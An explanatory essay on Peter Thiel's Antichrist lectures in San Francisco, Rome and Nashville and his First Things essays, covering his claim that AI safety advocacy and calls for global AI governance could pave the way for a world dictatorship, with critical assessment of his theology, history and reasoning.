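# Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures and their case against AI safety governance

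## What did Thiel say, where, and how did it become public?

Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures are a series of private talks about the final enemy in Christian prophecy. The best-known set took place in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and Thiel has since spoken on the theme in Paris, Rome and Nashville. He argues that people who warn of existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and call for worldwide controls on technology could help a totalitarian world state form. One of his main targets is AI safety, the research and advocacy intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

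Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and then Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to American defence, intelligence and immigration agencies. He was also Facebook's first outside investor. He supported Donald Trump in 2016. He also bankrolled the Senate campaign of J.D. Vance, now vice president (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*).

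### The religious terms

In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" occurs only in the letters of John, which warn that one is coming and that many have already come. Later Christians merged this figure with the "man of lawlessness" in the second letter to the Thessalonians and the beast in the Book of Revelation, which lets nobody buy or sell without its mark. This led to the tradition of the Antichrist as a final deceiver who takes Christ's place before the end of the world.

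Armageddon is the place in Revelation where the kings of the earth gather for the last battle. Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that would destroy civilisation, such as nuclear war or runaway AI. The katechon, Greek for "that which restrains", is the unnamed thing in Thessalonians that holds back the lawless one for the time being. Early Christian readers often took it to be the Roman Empire, and people have proposed other candidates ever since.

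Thiel uses "Antichrist" loosely. In a recorded interview for the Hoover Institution, he told Peter Robinson that one can think of it as a type, a system or a person, giving communism as an example of a system. In San Francisco he spoke of "an evil king or tyrant or anti-Messiah who appears in the end times", a line that The Advocate quotes from transcripts published by the Guardian. So when Thiel connects somebody with the Antichrist, he may mean the final dictator, a forerunner or part of a larger system, and he often doesn't say which.

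### San Francisco and the leak

Thiel had already tried out the material in off-the-record lectures at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* He had also made the core argument publicly in a 2025 New York Times podcast interview, where he said the way for an Antichrist to take over the world is that "you talk about Armageddon nonstop". Smith's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* quoted that interview when announcing the San Francisco series.

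Thiel gave four off-the-record lectures of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club, starting on 15 September 2025 and ending in early October. The host was the ACTS 17 Collective (Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society), a nonprofit that takes the gospel to wealthy people in technology. According to Michaelson, a critic of the series, tickets cost $200 and the organisers banned phones and streaming.

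Despite the secrecy, the lectures' contents became public almost at once. The Washington Post reviewed recordings and published its report on 10 October, and AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) relayed the main quotations the same day. The Guardian published passages from transcripts. Reason, a libertarian magazine, acquired its own recordings, and its article *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* attributes its quotations to particular lectures. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, also had transcripts. For *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, it checked them against audio, agreed not to publish the audio, and asked Thiel's organisation for comment but got no reply.

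There is little reason to doubt that the quotations are accurate. Where the Post's quotations (as AFP gives them) overlap with Reason's, they match almost exactly, although the two outlets interpreted the lectures very differently. Both may have worked from copies of the same recording, so the match is better evidence of careful transcription than of two independent sources. A bigger limitation is that most readers know the eight hours of lectures only through a few dozen sentences that journalists selected.

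Thiel doesn't seem to have minded the attention. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) reports that he joked during one lecture that secrecy is "a pretty good marketing shtick".

### "Greta or Eliezer"

The remark that travelled furthest came in the opening lecture. In the twenty-first century, Thiel said, the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he went on: "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s; the name now serves for anyone hostile to technology.)

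Greta is Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist. Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Thiel once helped fund. Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international halt to its development.

In the second lecture, Thiel added Nick Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Thunberg and changed his accusation. According to Reason's transcription, he described the three as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who spent many years at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership.

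News reports tended to conflate the two remarks, which are different accusations. In the first, Thiel says the Antichrist would be the sort of person who campaigns as Thunberg or Yudkowsky does. In the second, he casts them as legionnaires whose campaigning would clear the way for someone else. Lichtenberg interprets the legionnaires as unwitting and naive, not wicked. Thiel names no living person as the Antichrist in either remark, and Reason says he never identified one. The claim that all three argue for world government is Thiel's own.

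Much of the rest concerned money and states. In the third lecture he complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money" and described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as the beginnings of an Antichrist-like system. He called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, since a world state and the resistance to it could both start there. He also worried, for reasons unrelated to AI, that Vance was "too close to the Pope", because he feared "caesaropapist fusion", a union of religious and political power in the same hands.

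### Paris, Rome and two essays

Thiel's later talks in Europe are much harder to document. In January 2026 he spoke behind closed doors in Paris. Fortune (2026), drawing on Le Monde and Politico, reports that he had begun to link the Antichrist to what he calls the "end of modernity", and that he again used Thunberg as a leading example.

The Rome series began on Sunday 15 March and was planned to last four days. The Associated Press reported that the organisers were the Cluny Institute at the Catholic University of America and an Italian cultural association named after Vincenzo Gioberti. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, gives a good account of the reception, which included objections from a priest who has advised two popes on technology and from the Italian bishops' newspaper. Bove could say only that the content was likely to resemble the earlier lectures.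 The public record confirms that the event took place but contains very little about what Thiel told the audience.

The firmest evidence of Thiel's views is two essays he co-wrote for *First Things*, an American journal of religion and politics widely read by conservative Catholics. The first was "Voyages to the End of the World". The second, written with Sam Wolfe, was out by mid-July 2026, and Lichtenberg calls it Thiel's fullest public argument yet. It describes the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who talks of safety, ethics and global coordination, and who cites climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. The essays are the best source for Thiel's argument because signing them commits him to it in a way that remarks to a closed room do not. The recordings are useful for the names and the tone.

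### The pope

Thiel had already called Pope Leo XIV "a woke American pope" by the time of the Rome lectures, The Advocate reported in March 2026. In May 2026, Leo released his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, which gave Thiel a text to attack. In it, Leo calls for tighter international rules and strong ethical constraints on AI. He also writes that AI should be "disarmed" and that a small group of actors should not be left in charge of it, according to ChinaTechNews's *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

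Thiel answered on 30 June, during a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado; the National Catholic Reporter confirms the date. CNN's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he accused Pope Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, and its headline describes the pope as "working for the Chinese Communists". Thiel argued that Americans might heed the pope and slow down while China carried on. The word "inadvertently" matters a good deal, but it is CNN's and falls outside the quotation marks. The session was not being recorded, according to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026), so nobody can check the wording against a tape. ChinaTechNews adds that the audience laughed, so the accusation was at least partly a joke, though Thiel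 went on making it.

Thiel returned to the theme on 24 September, in Berlin according to *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (Hale, 2026), a newsletter written in support of the pope. In the version given by *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026), he said, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." This argument is about competition between states and does not depend on the Antichrist. He took up the theology again four days later.

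### Nashville

The Pamphleteer, a local news outlet, organised the Nashville lectures with Meriwether Academy. Its listing, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, gives four Mondays from 28 September to 19 October 2026, at $100 for the set. The listing describes a "closed-door, off-the-record event" and bans devices. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, describes guards at the Freemasons' Grand Lodge of Tennessee also taking away notebooks, pens and even Bibles on the first night, so attendees who later wrote about the lectures were probably working from memory.

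Recordings got out anyway, and the Nashville Scene had several full ones, along with transcripts, less than an hour after the first lecture, Motycka writes in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. Politico obtained recordings of the first two evenings and reported on them on 8 October. Tuddenham (2026) repeats Politico's quotations in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* and notes that Thiel's representatives did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

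On these tapes Thiel talks less about people who predict doom than about politicians and clergy who, he thinks, have noticed that voters dislike AI. "Both Obama and the pope fall into this category," he said. Barack Obama had spent part of September urging Democrats to work out a plan for AI, and Thiel's explanation was that the party had no ideas but could "at least oppose AI". He said Pope Leo "needed something politically popular" to draw attention away from the Church's child sex abuse scandals. The charge against the pope had changed since June, from accidentally helping China to deliberately exploiting public fear. Thiel offered no evidence about Leo's motives in the passages that Politico released.

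He also told the audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety. Thiel had said earlier that the Antichrist would probably look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even an effective altruist. In Nashville, he added a claim about the movement's influence inside AI companies and laboratories.

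The most detailed account of the third evening, 12 October, comes from a listener who thought Thiel a crank. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) reports that Thiel blamed Yudkowsky and people like him for holding up AI and new financial instruments, handed cash to an audience member to make a point about the value of money, and said that the Antichrist would impose strict controls on financial transactions. The wording is the listener's and the tone is scornful, but the part about money closely matches the San Francisco recordings, so it is easier to trust than the report's judgments.

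The last lecture also became public through a recording. Hale (2026), in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, quotes Thiel telling the city that it was "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and that it should get over its inferiority complex "and fight", though he did not say exactly whom. Motycka reports in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that after some six hours of lectures over the four Mondays, Thiel had still not said who the Antichrist was.

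## Why does Thiel think AI safety could lead to a world dictatorship?

Thiel can leave the Antichrist unnamed because his argument is mostly about how a world dictatorship could arise, not who would run it. He thinks that technological progress has slowed badly, that some technologies could still destroy civilisation, and that frightened people will accept a single world government in return for protection. That government would be a tyranny, with no other country to escape to. He set out most of this argument in his October 2024 Hoover Institution interview with Peter Robinson, nearly a year before the San Francisco lectures. His June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat adds the most about AI.

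### Stagnation

Thiel's argument starts from the claim that since about 1970, computers and the internet have kept improving while progress in energy, transport and much else has slowed greatly. Commonweal gives the usual shorthand, "we were promised flying cars and we got 140 characters", which refers to Twitter's former limit on the length of a post.

The statistics partly support Thiel's claim of stagnation. American productivity has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the quarter-century before, apart from a revival between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. What counts as progress is harder to settle. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a response to the Douthat interview, accepts his complaint about rigid institutions but argues that small advances often combine into large ones, and that the internet and AI are far from trivial.

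Thiel cares about growth for political reasons as well as economic ones. In a growing economy, one group can gain without another losing. He told Robinson that without growth we would get a "zero sum nasty Malthusian society" that drifts towards totalitarianism "because the pie won't grow". He had in mind the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. So although he grants that some technologies are dangerous, he thinks it is "even more dangerous not to do them".

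He calls this an intuition, and the evidence for it is mixed. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still a democracy, while China grew very fast for decades under one-party rule.

Thiel told Douthat that AI looked about as big as the internet of the late 1990s, enough to create some great companies and add a little to growth, but perhaps not enough to end the stagnation. When Douthat asked whether AI might turn out clever but conformist, Thiel said it was still worth trying. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* quotes his reason: "If you don't have AI. Wow, there's just nothing going on." He wants to press ahead with AI largely because he sees so little else happening. This modest estimate fits awkwardly with his references to AI as a possible Armageddon, since a technology on the scale of the 1990s internet is unlikely to destroy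 civilisation.

### "One world or none"

Thiel acknowledges the dangers of AI. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay in First Things written with Sam Wolfe, he says that young people "understand and fear the existential dangers" of climate change, AI, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons. He objects to one-world governance, which he told Douthat is the "default political solution" to all such risks. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, highlights that line in a friendly commentary, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, and thinks it explains why Thiel gave the lectures at all.

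Thiel's main example is *One World or None*, a short 1946 film about the atomic bomb. Robinson played a clip during his interview with Thiel, and Thiel and Wolfe return to the film in *Voyages to the End of the World*, their November 2025 essay in *First Things*. They quote the narrator's demand that the United Nations "establish a worldwide control of atomic energy" and his warning that the choice is "life or death". They also quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, agreeing that "without world government there could be no permanent peace".

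Oppenheimer's remark supports Thiel and Wolfe's point better than the film does. In the passage they quote, the film's narrator asks for international control of one technology. The United States proposed something similar in the summer of 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority and left states to govern everything else. Thiel and Wolfe also cite John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech at American University as a revival of the one-world idea. But a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed within two months, and the Cold War continued.

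Thiel argues that enforcing limits on one dangerous thing would require an authority powerful enough to control the whole world. If a danger is absolute, he told Robinson, decisions about it have to be made at the very top, and "it's not gonna be decided by the city of Palo Alto". He takes the case of AI from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he reads as a call for effective world government and extremely effective policing. To stop anybody anywhere from programming a dangerous AI, he says, an authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It might also have to discourage unusual opinions, since those could lead a scientist to build something forbidden.

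Thiel's step from AI safety to dictatorship depends on what it would take to build a catastrophic AI. If anyone with a laptop could do it, preventing it might require watching everyone, but inspectors would have far less to watch if it took an enormous data centre full of specialised chips.

Thiel dislikes the idea of a world state no matter who runs it. He cites Lord Acton's maxim about absolute power and adds that a world government would have no rival to check it and "no outside left". Robinson raised the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that big government can be good if it rests on Christian ethics and leaves small problems to local bodies. Thiel didn't believe the power would stay local. He also wondered what tax rates would be like if nobody could move away, and compared the result to "East Germany with no escape".

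In a lecture passage that Michaelson takes from the Guardian's tapes, Thiel says that "one world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" are "completely the same question". The wording still changes how people answer. Anybody would choose one world over none, but people offered the Antichrist or Armageddon see two evils and look for something else. That is why he told Robinson that the biblical language "sounds crazier, but it's actually more hopeful".

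### How the Antichrist wins

Thiel developed his account of the Antichrist's rise to fill what he calls a plot hole in two works of fiction: a short tale of the Antichrist published in 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, and the 1907 novel *Lord of the World* by the English Catholic priest Robert Hugh Benson. Both imagine a brilliant and much-loved man who comes to rule the world, but Thiel complains that neither explains how he does it. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of, and people hand over their souls.

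This is a little hard on Solovyov, whose Europe unites after throwing off half a century of foreign rule and whose Antichrist wins admirers with a bestselling book, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. Thiel and Wolfe discuss the book themselves in their July 2026 essay. But the question is reasonable, and Thiel sharpened it in San Francisco, in a passage printed by The Nerd Reich, by pointing out that the Antichrist "only has one lifetime" to take over the world.

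Thiel thinks people might accept a worldwide surveillance state, which nobody would choose for its own sake, if they were frightened enough of the alternative. Readers in 1900 couldn't imagine weapons that might end civilisation, but after 1945 everybody could. In his account, the Antichrist talks about Armageddon nonstop to frighten people, then offers to save them.

*Voyages to the End of the World* tells the same story through literature. It begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), about a hidden island whose scientists have mastered nature. Thiel and Wolfe decide that Joabin, a merchant who explains the island's customs to visitors, is secretly its ruler and the Antichrist. Their evidence is thin. They rely on Joabin being Jewish, on a joke about how the narrator knows Joabin is circumcised, from which they conclude that Joabin is gay, and on the island's name, which they translate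 as "son of peace" or "son of safety". They want Bacon to provide an Antichrist who attracts people by offering them technology. They think that after Hiroshima he would do better to offer protection from it. This explains why Thiel calls the modern Antichrist a Luddite, although Lichtenberg reports that in earlier centuries he might have expected a mad scientist like Dr Strangelove.

Their best example is *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's superhero comic of 1986–87. The United States and the Soviet Union are close to nuclear war. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire also known as Ozymandias, is a pacifist and a vegetarian who wants to unite the world. He builds a giant fake alien and drops it on New York, killing millions, and the superpowers make peace to face the invader. (Thiel and Wolfe mention the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who doubted that humanity could unite politically without an enemy from another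 planet.) The vigilante Rorschach discovers the truth and insists on telling it, even if that means war. Another hero, Doctor Manhattan, kills him to keep the peace.

Veidt is a clear example of the mechanism, a kind and gifted man who gains power over the world by terrifying it. But unlike the people Thiel accuses, he invented the threat and knew it was false. Thiel and Wolfe also write that the superpowers set up a world government, whereas in the comic they stop fighting and start to cooperate. As with the 1946 film, Thiel and Wolfe treat international cooperation as if it were already a world state.

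Thiel and Wolfe answer *Watchmen* with *One Piece*, Eiichiro Oda's long-running Japanese comic about pirates. Moore ends his story soon after the bargain, when the peace still seems worth it. Oda begins eight centuries into the rule of a World Government, which suppresses old technology and orders the execution of the scientist who reveals it. Thiel and Wolfe identify its hidden ruler, Imu, with the Antichrist. The comparison illustrates their point about permanence well, because it sets the lives Veidt saved from nuclear war against what people lose over eight hundred years under a world government. But a fictional story isn't evidence of how likely such a government is.

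### Why sincere people are a danger

On this account, the Antichrist could use fear and institutions that other people had created. In his second San Francisco lecture, according to Reason, Thiel borrowed Thomas Hobbes's image of the all-powerful state as a Leviathan and said that the Antichrist would ride it "to take over the world". A researcher who honestly believes that AI may kill everyone persuades the public to be afraid, and is often more convincing for being sincere. A treaty made for good reasons can still leave behind inspectors and powers that a later ruler can use.

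Thiel also thinks people play down the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to all the other dangers. He told Robinson that talk of Armageddon is respectable, but that talk of the Antichrist makes people ask "what planet are you from?" In February 2024 he had told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that a list of existential risks ought to include a totalitarian world state. He went further with Robinson, saying that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, "because no one's worried about it".

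That last inference doesn't work. A danger isn't more likely because few people are studying it, though that may be a good reason to study it, as effective altruists reason when they look for neglected problems. It also isn't true that no one worries about a world dictatorship. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on the risk of permanent world totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited.

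Thiel himself also talks about Armageddon often. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist? NYT Didn’t Think to Ask*, The Nerd Reich suggests that by his own test he is a good candidate for the Antichrist. He could reasonably reply that he doesn't ask for worldwide powers to prevent Armageddon, but then a warning without such a remedy doesn't meet the test. By that standard, somebody who warned that AI might kill everyone but proposed only national laws would do little for the Antichrist beyond adding to the general alarm.

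Thiel also says that in the Bible, the Antichrist comes before Armageddon. He told Robinson that the world state might not work, because there could be "a fantastic communist government, but somehow the AI still goes mad". People would then have given up their freedom without preventing the catastrophe.

### The machinery that exists already

Thiel thinks parts of this system already exist. In one lecture, he complained about how hard it has become to hide money and went through the details. The Patriot Act gave American authorities more power over banks, and Swiss bank secrecy has largely gone. Most countries outside the United States take part in the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities exchange information about foreigners' accounts. American citizens owe tax wherever they live. Banks route payment instructions through one messaging network, SWIFT. According to AFP, he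 said the rich have only an "illusion of power and autonomy". He connected all this with the mark of the beast in Revelation.

Thiel also told Douthat that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulates medicines for the whole world because other countries defer to it, and that the American nuclear regulator has a similar influence over reactor designs. He described the past fifty years as a time when the world submitted to "peace and safety". In his view, cautious regulators with worldwide reach are one cause of the stagnation his argument starts from.

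These examples show that a rule can spread across borders without any world parliament voting for it. They are weaker evidence of a world state. Countries often follow the FDA, but they don't have to. Britain, for example, authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine nine days before the FDA did. Under the Common Reporting Standard, governments share information but still set their own taxes. Sanctions are mostly weapons that some states use against others. And governments built the financial controls because of terrorism, crime and tax evasion, so they are poor evidence that fear of human extinction produces such systems.

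### Palantir

Douthat asked Thiel whether he might be hastening the outcome he fears. He imagined an Antichrist who ends technological progress but adds, "I really like what Palantir has done so far." A ruler who used fear of technology to impose order would need surveillance tools, and Thiel has invested in them.

Thiel answered, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing," but gave no reason why an Antichrist couldn't use Palantir's software. Douthat said he didn't think so either and was more interested in how the world could come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel then discussed the FDA and the fifty years of submission.

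Thiel has long held that AI itself centralises power, which makes the question harder for him. In a 2018 debate at Stanford with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, he called cryptocurrency libertarian because it decentralises control, and AI communist because it centralises it. If he is right, the keystroke-monitoring state he fears would probably run on AI, and slowing AI down might make such a state harder to build.

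Thiel came closer to an answer in San Francisco. He said PayPal began as an attempt to build technology that could evade the world's "powers and principalities", but "in some ways it got co-opted", and people then needed new things such as Bitcoin. He called both PayPal and Palantir alternatives that "get partially co-opted" yet will never be "simply in sync with DC". He could also have argued that Palantir strengthens national governments, and that strong, separate nations stand in the way of a world state. That argument would at least be consistent, though a world state could still inherit the software.

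A theologian writing for the University of Southern California's Dornsife college objects that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from tools that could enable them. In December 2026, Smiley included his surveillance technology among her reasons for asking whether he might be the Antichrist himself. Lichtenberg makes the broader charge that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This is a good reason to check Thiel's claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. He is more persuasive when he argues that the theology makes it very hard to discuss any particular AI rule in good faith, because it treats the rule's supporters as helpers of the Antichrist.

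### "Peace and safety"

Thiel relies on 1 Thessalonians 5:3 more than any other verse, and takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from it. He told Robinson that there is "nothing wrong with peace and safety" as such. He thinks the slogan has become dangerous because the alternative is now the destruction of everything, so people will give up far more for peace and safety than they would have in 1750.

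The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist. Paul has just written that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, and he continues: "For when they shall say, Peace and safety; then sudden destruction cometh upon them." On the usual reading, "they" are ordinary people who wrongly feel secure. Many scholars also see a criticism of Roman propaganda, which promised peace and security under the emperors. To make "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan, Thiel has to combine this verse with the passage about the man of lawlessness in the second letter. He didn't invent this connection, since some Christians who study prophecy also make it and expect the Antichrist to bring a false peace. But The Nerd Reich is right to call the interpretation disputed. Thiel and Wolfe aren't quite consistent about it either, since they wrote in 2025 that the words "herald the Antichrist's appearance"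 and in 2026 that the words are his slogan.

If Paul is warning against complacency, his description fits people who say that everything is fine, and Yudkowsky plainly isn't one of them. Thiel's argument requires Paul's words to be an offer that a ruler makes to people who are already afraid. The other text he used in San Francisco, Matthew 24:6, has the same problem. Thiel cited it for the idea that the Antichrist will talk about Armageddon constantly. In that verse Jesus tells his followers that they will hear of wars and shouldn't be troubled, but he doesn't say who will spread this news.

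### "Neither"

Thiel and Wolfe write that a Christian asked to choose between the Antichrist and Armageddon answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". Thiel told Robinson that he isn't a Calvinist and doesn't believe the outcome is fixed. In his view, people have room to act and should start by thinking hard about the choice.

Thiel was most specific about trade. He thinks that ending globalisation is close to impossible and that trusting it to work out by itself is foolish. He cited Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion*, a bestseller that argued in 1910, four years before the First World War, that war between the great powers made no economic sense. He advised countries to keep trading but to send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they will fight over the details. AI agreements could be treated the same way, with sceptical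 negotiators who insist on narrow powers and a way out, though Thiel didn't propose this. He said only that we need some way to talk about technologies that are dangerous to build and, in his view, more dangerous to give up.

In San Francisco, Thiel declined to offer a "systematic formula", Reason reports, and told his listeners to think for themselves. He accepts that nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI could bring about Armageddon, and he explains at length why a world government would be a terrible way to prevent it. The largest gap in his argument is that he doesn't say what should prevent it instead.

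## How does the argument grow out of his earlier views on democracy, exit and violence?

Thiel developed parts of this argument over about twenty years. He wrote about the Antichrist and the promise of "peace and security" in 2004, about escaping from politics in 2009, and about technology as a Christian cause in 2015. None of these essays discusses AI regulation, and the earliest describes the Antichrist as a master of technology rather than an enemy of it.

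### Violence

The deepest influence is René Girard, a French literary scholar and theorist of religion who taught at Stanford. Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying each other. They end up wanting the same things and become rivals, and the rivalry can spread until a whole community is fighting. In his account, early societies stopped the fighting by blaming one person for everything and killing them. The peace that followed seemed to confirm the victim's guilt. Girard called this scapegoating, and he believed that the Bible exposed it by taking the victim's side. But scapegoating can't bring peace once people know the victims are innocent, so the modern world has no reliable way to stop its rivalries.

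In *The Straussian Moment*, an essay he wrote for a 2004 conference at Stanford and published in 2007, Thiel applied this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He begins with the fact that technology now lets "a tiny number of people" do unprecedented damage, which is also the starting point of Bostrom's argument about vulnerable worlds. Thiel concluded then that the West needed more security and less freedom, a trade he was warning people against twenty years later. He also dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of individual rights as an anachronism.

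The essay also introduces Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies, and concluded that no state could unite all of humanity politically because it would have no enemy. But he thought humanity might give up politics altogether and settle into a worldwide system of commerce and entertainment, and he feared that only the Antichrist could bring this about. Thiel quotes a passage in which Schmitt's Antichrist is a "sinister magician" who subdues nature and gives people ease and comfort. This figure wins the world over with technology, whereas the Luddite of the San Francisco lectures uses the same slogan but opposes technology.

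Thiel didn't accept Schmitt's remedy. He wrote that if the West fought Islam with the ferocity of the Crusades, its victory would be Pyrrhic, because people soon become like the enemies they choose. He ended by advising Christian leaders to side with peace "in every close case".

A passage in the middle of the essay is harder to reconcile with his later views. While discussing Leo Strauss, a philosopher who believed that great writers hide dangerous truths between the lines, Thiel suggests looking past the United Nations to Echelon, which he describes as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services. He calls it "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". A worldwide spy network under American leadership is quite close to the keystroke-monitoring authority he now fears. UnHerd interprets the essay as a covert endorsement of Strauss's project. The European Conservative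 interprets it as an attempt to show that Girard understood modernity better, but questions why Thiel then named it after Strauss. Thiel later says that the Straussian triumph may be brief, but he never rejects Echelon, although he rejects Schmitt's politics outright. He had also co-founded Palantir the year before the conference.

### Does Girard lead to Thiel?

Leslie, in *From Philosophy to Power*, disagrees with critics on the left, such as Sam Kriss in Harper's, who have treated Girard's thought as a source of Thiel's right-wing politics. Leslie and Thiel both belonged to the small reading group that met with Girard at Stanford in the 1990s, and Leslie thinks Thiel distorts what Girard taught. Girard regarded imitation as an "extreme openness" to other people, which can produce heroism and devotion as well as murder, and he saw violence as very common but not inevitable. Leslie attributes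 Thiel's darker view partly to Robert Hamerton-Kelly, the campus minister who organised the group and who saw human violence as automatic. Leslie also points out that Girard, in his late book *Battling to the End*, said Schmitt's cause was "lost".

Leslie is convincing about Girard but sometimes unfair to Thiel. He says Thiel labels Islam the "providential enemy of the West", but Thiel's essay uses those words in a hypothetical that Thiel then rejects. Girard was pessimistic too. He thought rivalry was escalating around the world and the old restraints were failing, and First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* treats his view of the end times as central to Thiel's.

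Thiel seems to have taken from Girard the view that human conflict is now global and could end everything. That view doesn't imply that regulators are more dangerous than weapons, and someone who held it could just as easily support arms control. Girard's theory also gives its followers a reason to be careful about accusations, so a Girardian who blames a society's stagnation on a few named campaigners ought to worry that he is scapegoating them.

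### Exit

In his 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, *The Education of a Libertarian*, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He complained that voters don't much like capitalism. The financial crisis had just produced more debt and more government, and he thought the trend went back to the 1920s. He blamed the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, calling both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians". After an outcry, he added that he didn't want to disenfranchise anybody but had "little hope that voting will make things better".

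He proposed to escape from politics instead of winning at it. Because he saw "no truly free places left in our world", he looked for new ones, and he considered three:

- The internet was the nearest. PayPal's founders had wanted to create a currency beyond the control of governments, and Facebook allowed communities that ignored national borders. But he admitted that an escape into virtual worlds might be "more imaginary than real".
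- Outer space offered unlimited room, but rockets had improved so little since the 1960s that he didn't expect a libertarian future there before the second half of this century.
- Seasteading, the founding of autonomous settlements on the ocean, fell in between. He thought it might soon be affordable.

Thiel funded some of this himself, giving $500,000 in 2008 to help start the Seasteading Institute, run by Patri Friedman. Cavanaugh's *We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment* lists the institute among the libertarian causes Thiel had supported by 2010. His enthusiasm faded, and in 2017 he told the New York Times that floating cities weren't yet feasible from an engineering perspective.

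Thiel's interest in exit connects to his Antichrist argument because a world state is the one political order nobody can leave. In 2009 he was trying to get away from ordinary democracies and never mentioned a world state, but in 2024 he told Robinson that such a state would have no outside. In his 2025 interview with Douthat, he said that Elon Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political project after realising that the American government and "woke" AI would follow the settlers there. Interpreters have supplied the link to Thiel's older schemes. USC Dornsife, for example, presents floating cities and planetary colonies as his way out of both collapse and tyranny. The inference is reasonable, and it helps explain why he fears a world state more than the catastrophes it might prevent, since for someone who has lost hope in voting, the freedom to leave is the main protection against bad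 government.

By October 2016, Thiel had spoken for Trump at the Republican convention and given more than a million dollars to help elect him. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, describes this as a turn to more practical measures. It is one reason people connect Thiel with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to replace democracy with rule by a kind of chief executive.

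Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in Tlon, the software company that Yarvin co-founded. In private emails that BuzzFeed published in 2017, Yarvin boasted that he had been coaching Thiel and that Thiel largely agreed with him, though the only source for this is Yarvin himself. When Barton Gellman of The Atlantic asked Thiel about Yarvin's programme in 2023, Thiel said that it wouldn't work and would end up looking like Xi's China or Putin's Russia. Yarvin imagined a world of many small states competing for residents. Both men favour exit and have a low opinion of democracy, but the record doesn't show that Thiel wants a dictator.

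### Progress as a Christian cause

Thiel's 2009 essay describes a "deadly race between politics and technology", but it gives only libertarian reasons to want technology to win. He added religious reasons in *Against Edenism*, published in First Things in 2015. He argues that the Bible starts in a garden and ends in a city, so Christians should not try to return to Eden. He also thinks they couldn't, because he estimates that the planet could have supported about ten million people in Neolithic comfort, and he expects ten billion in the next century.

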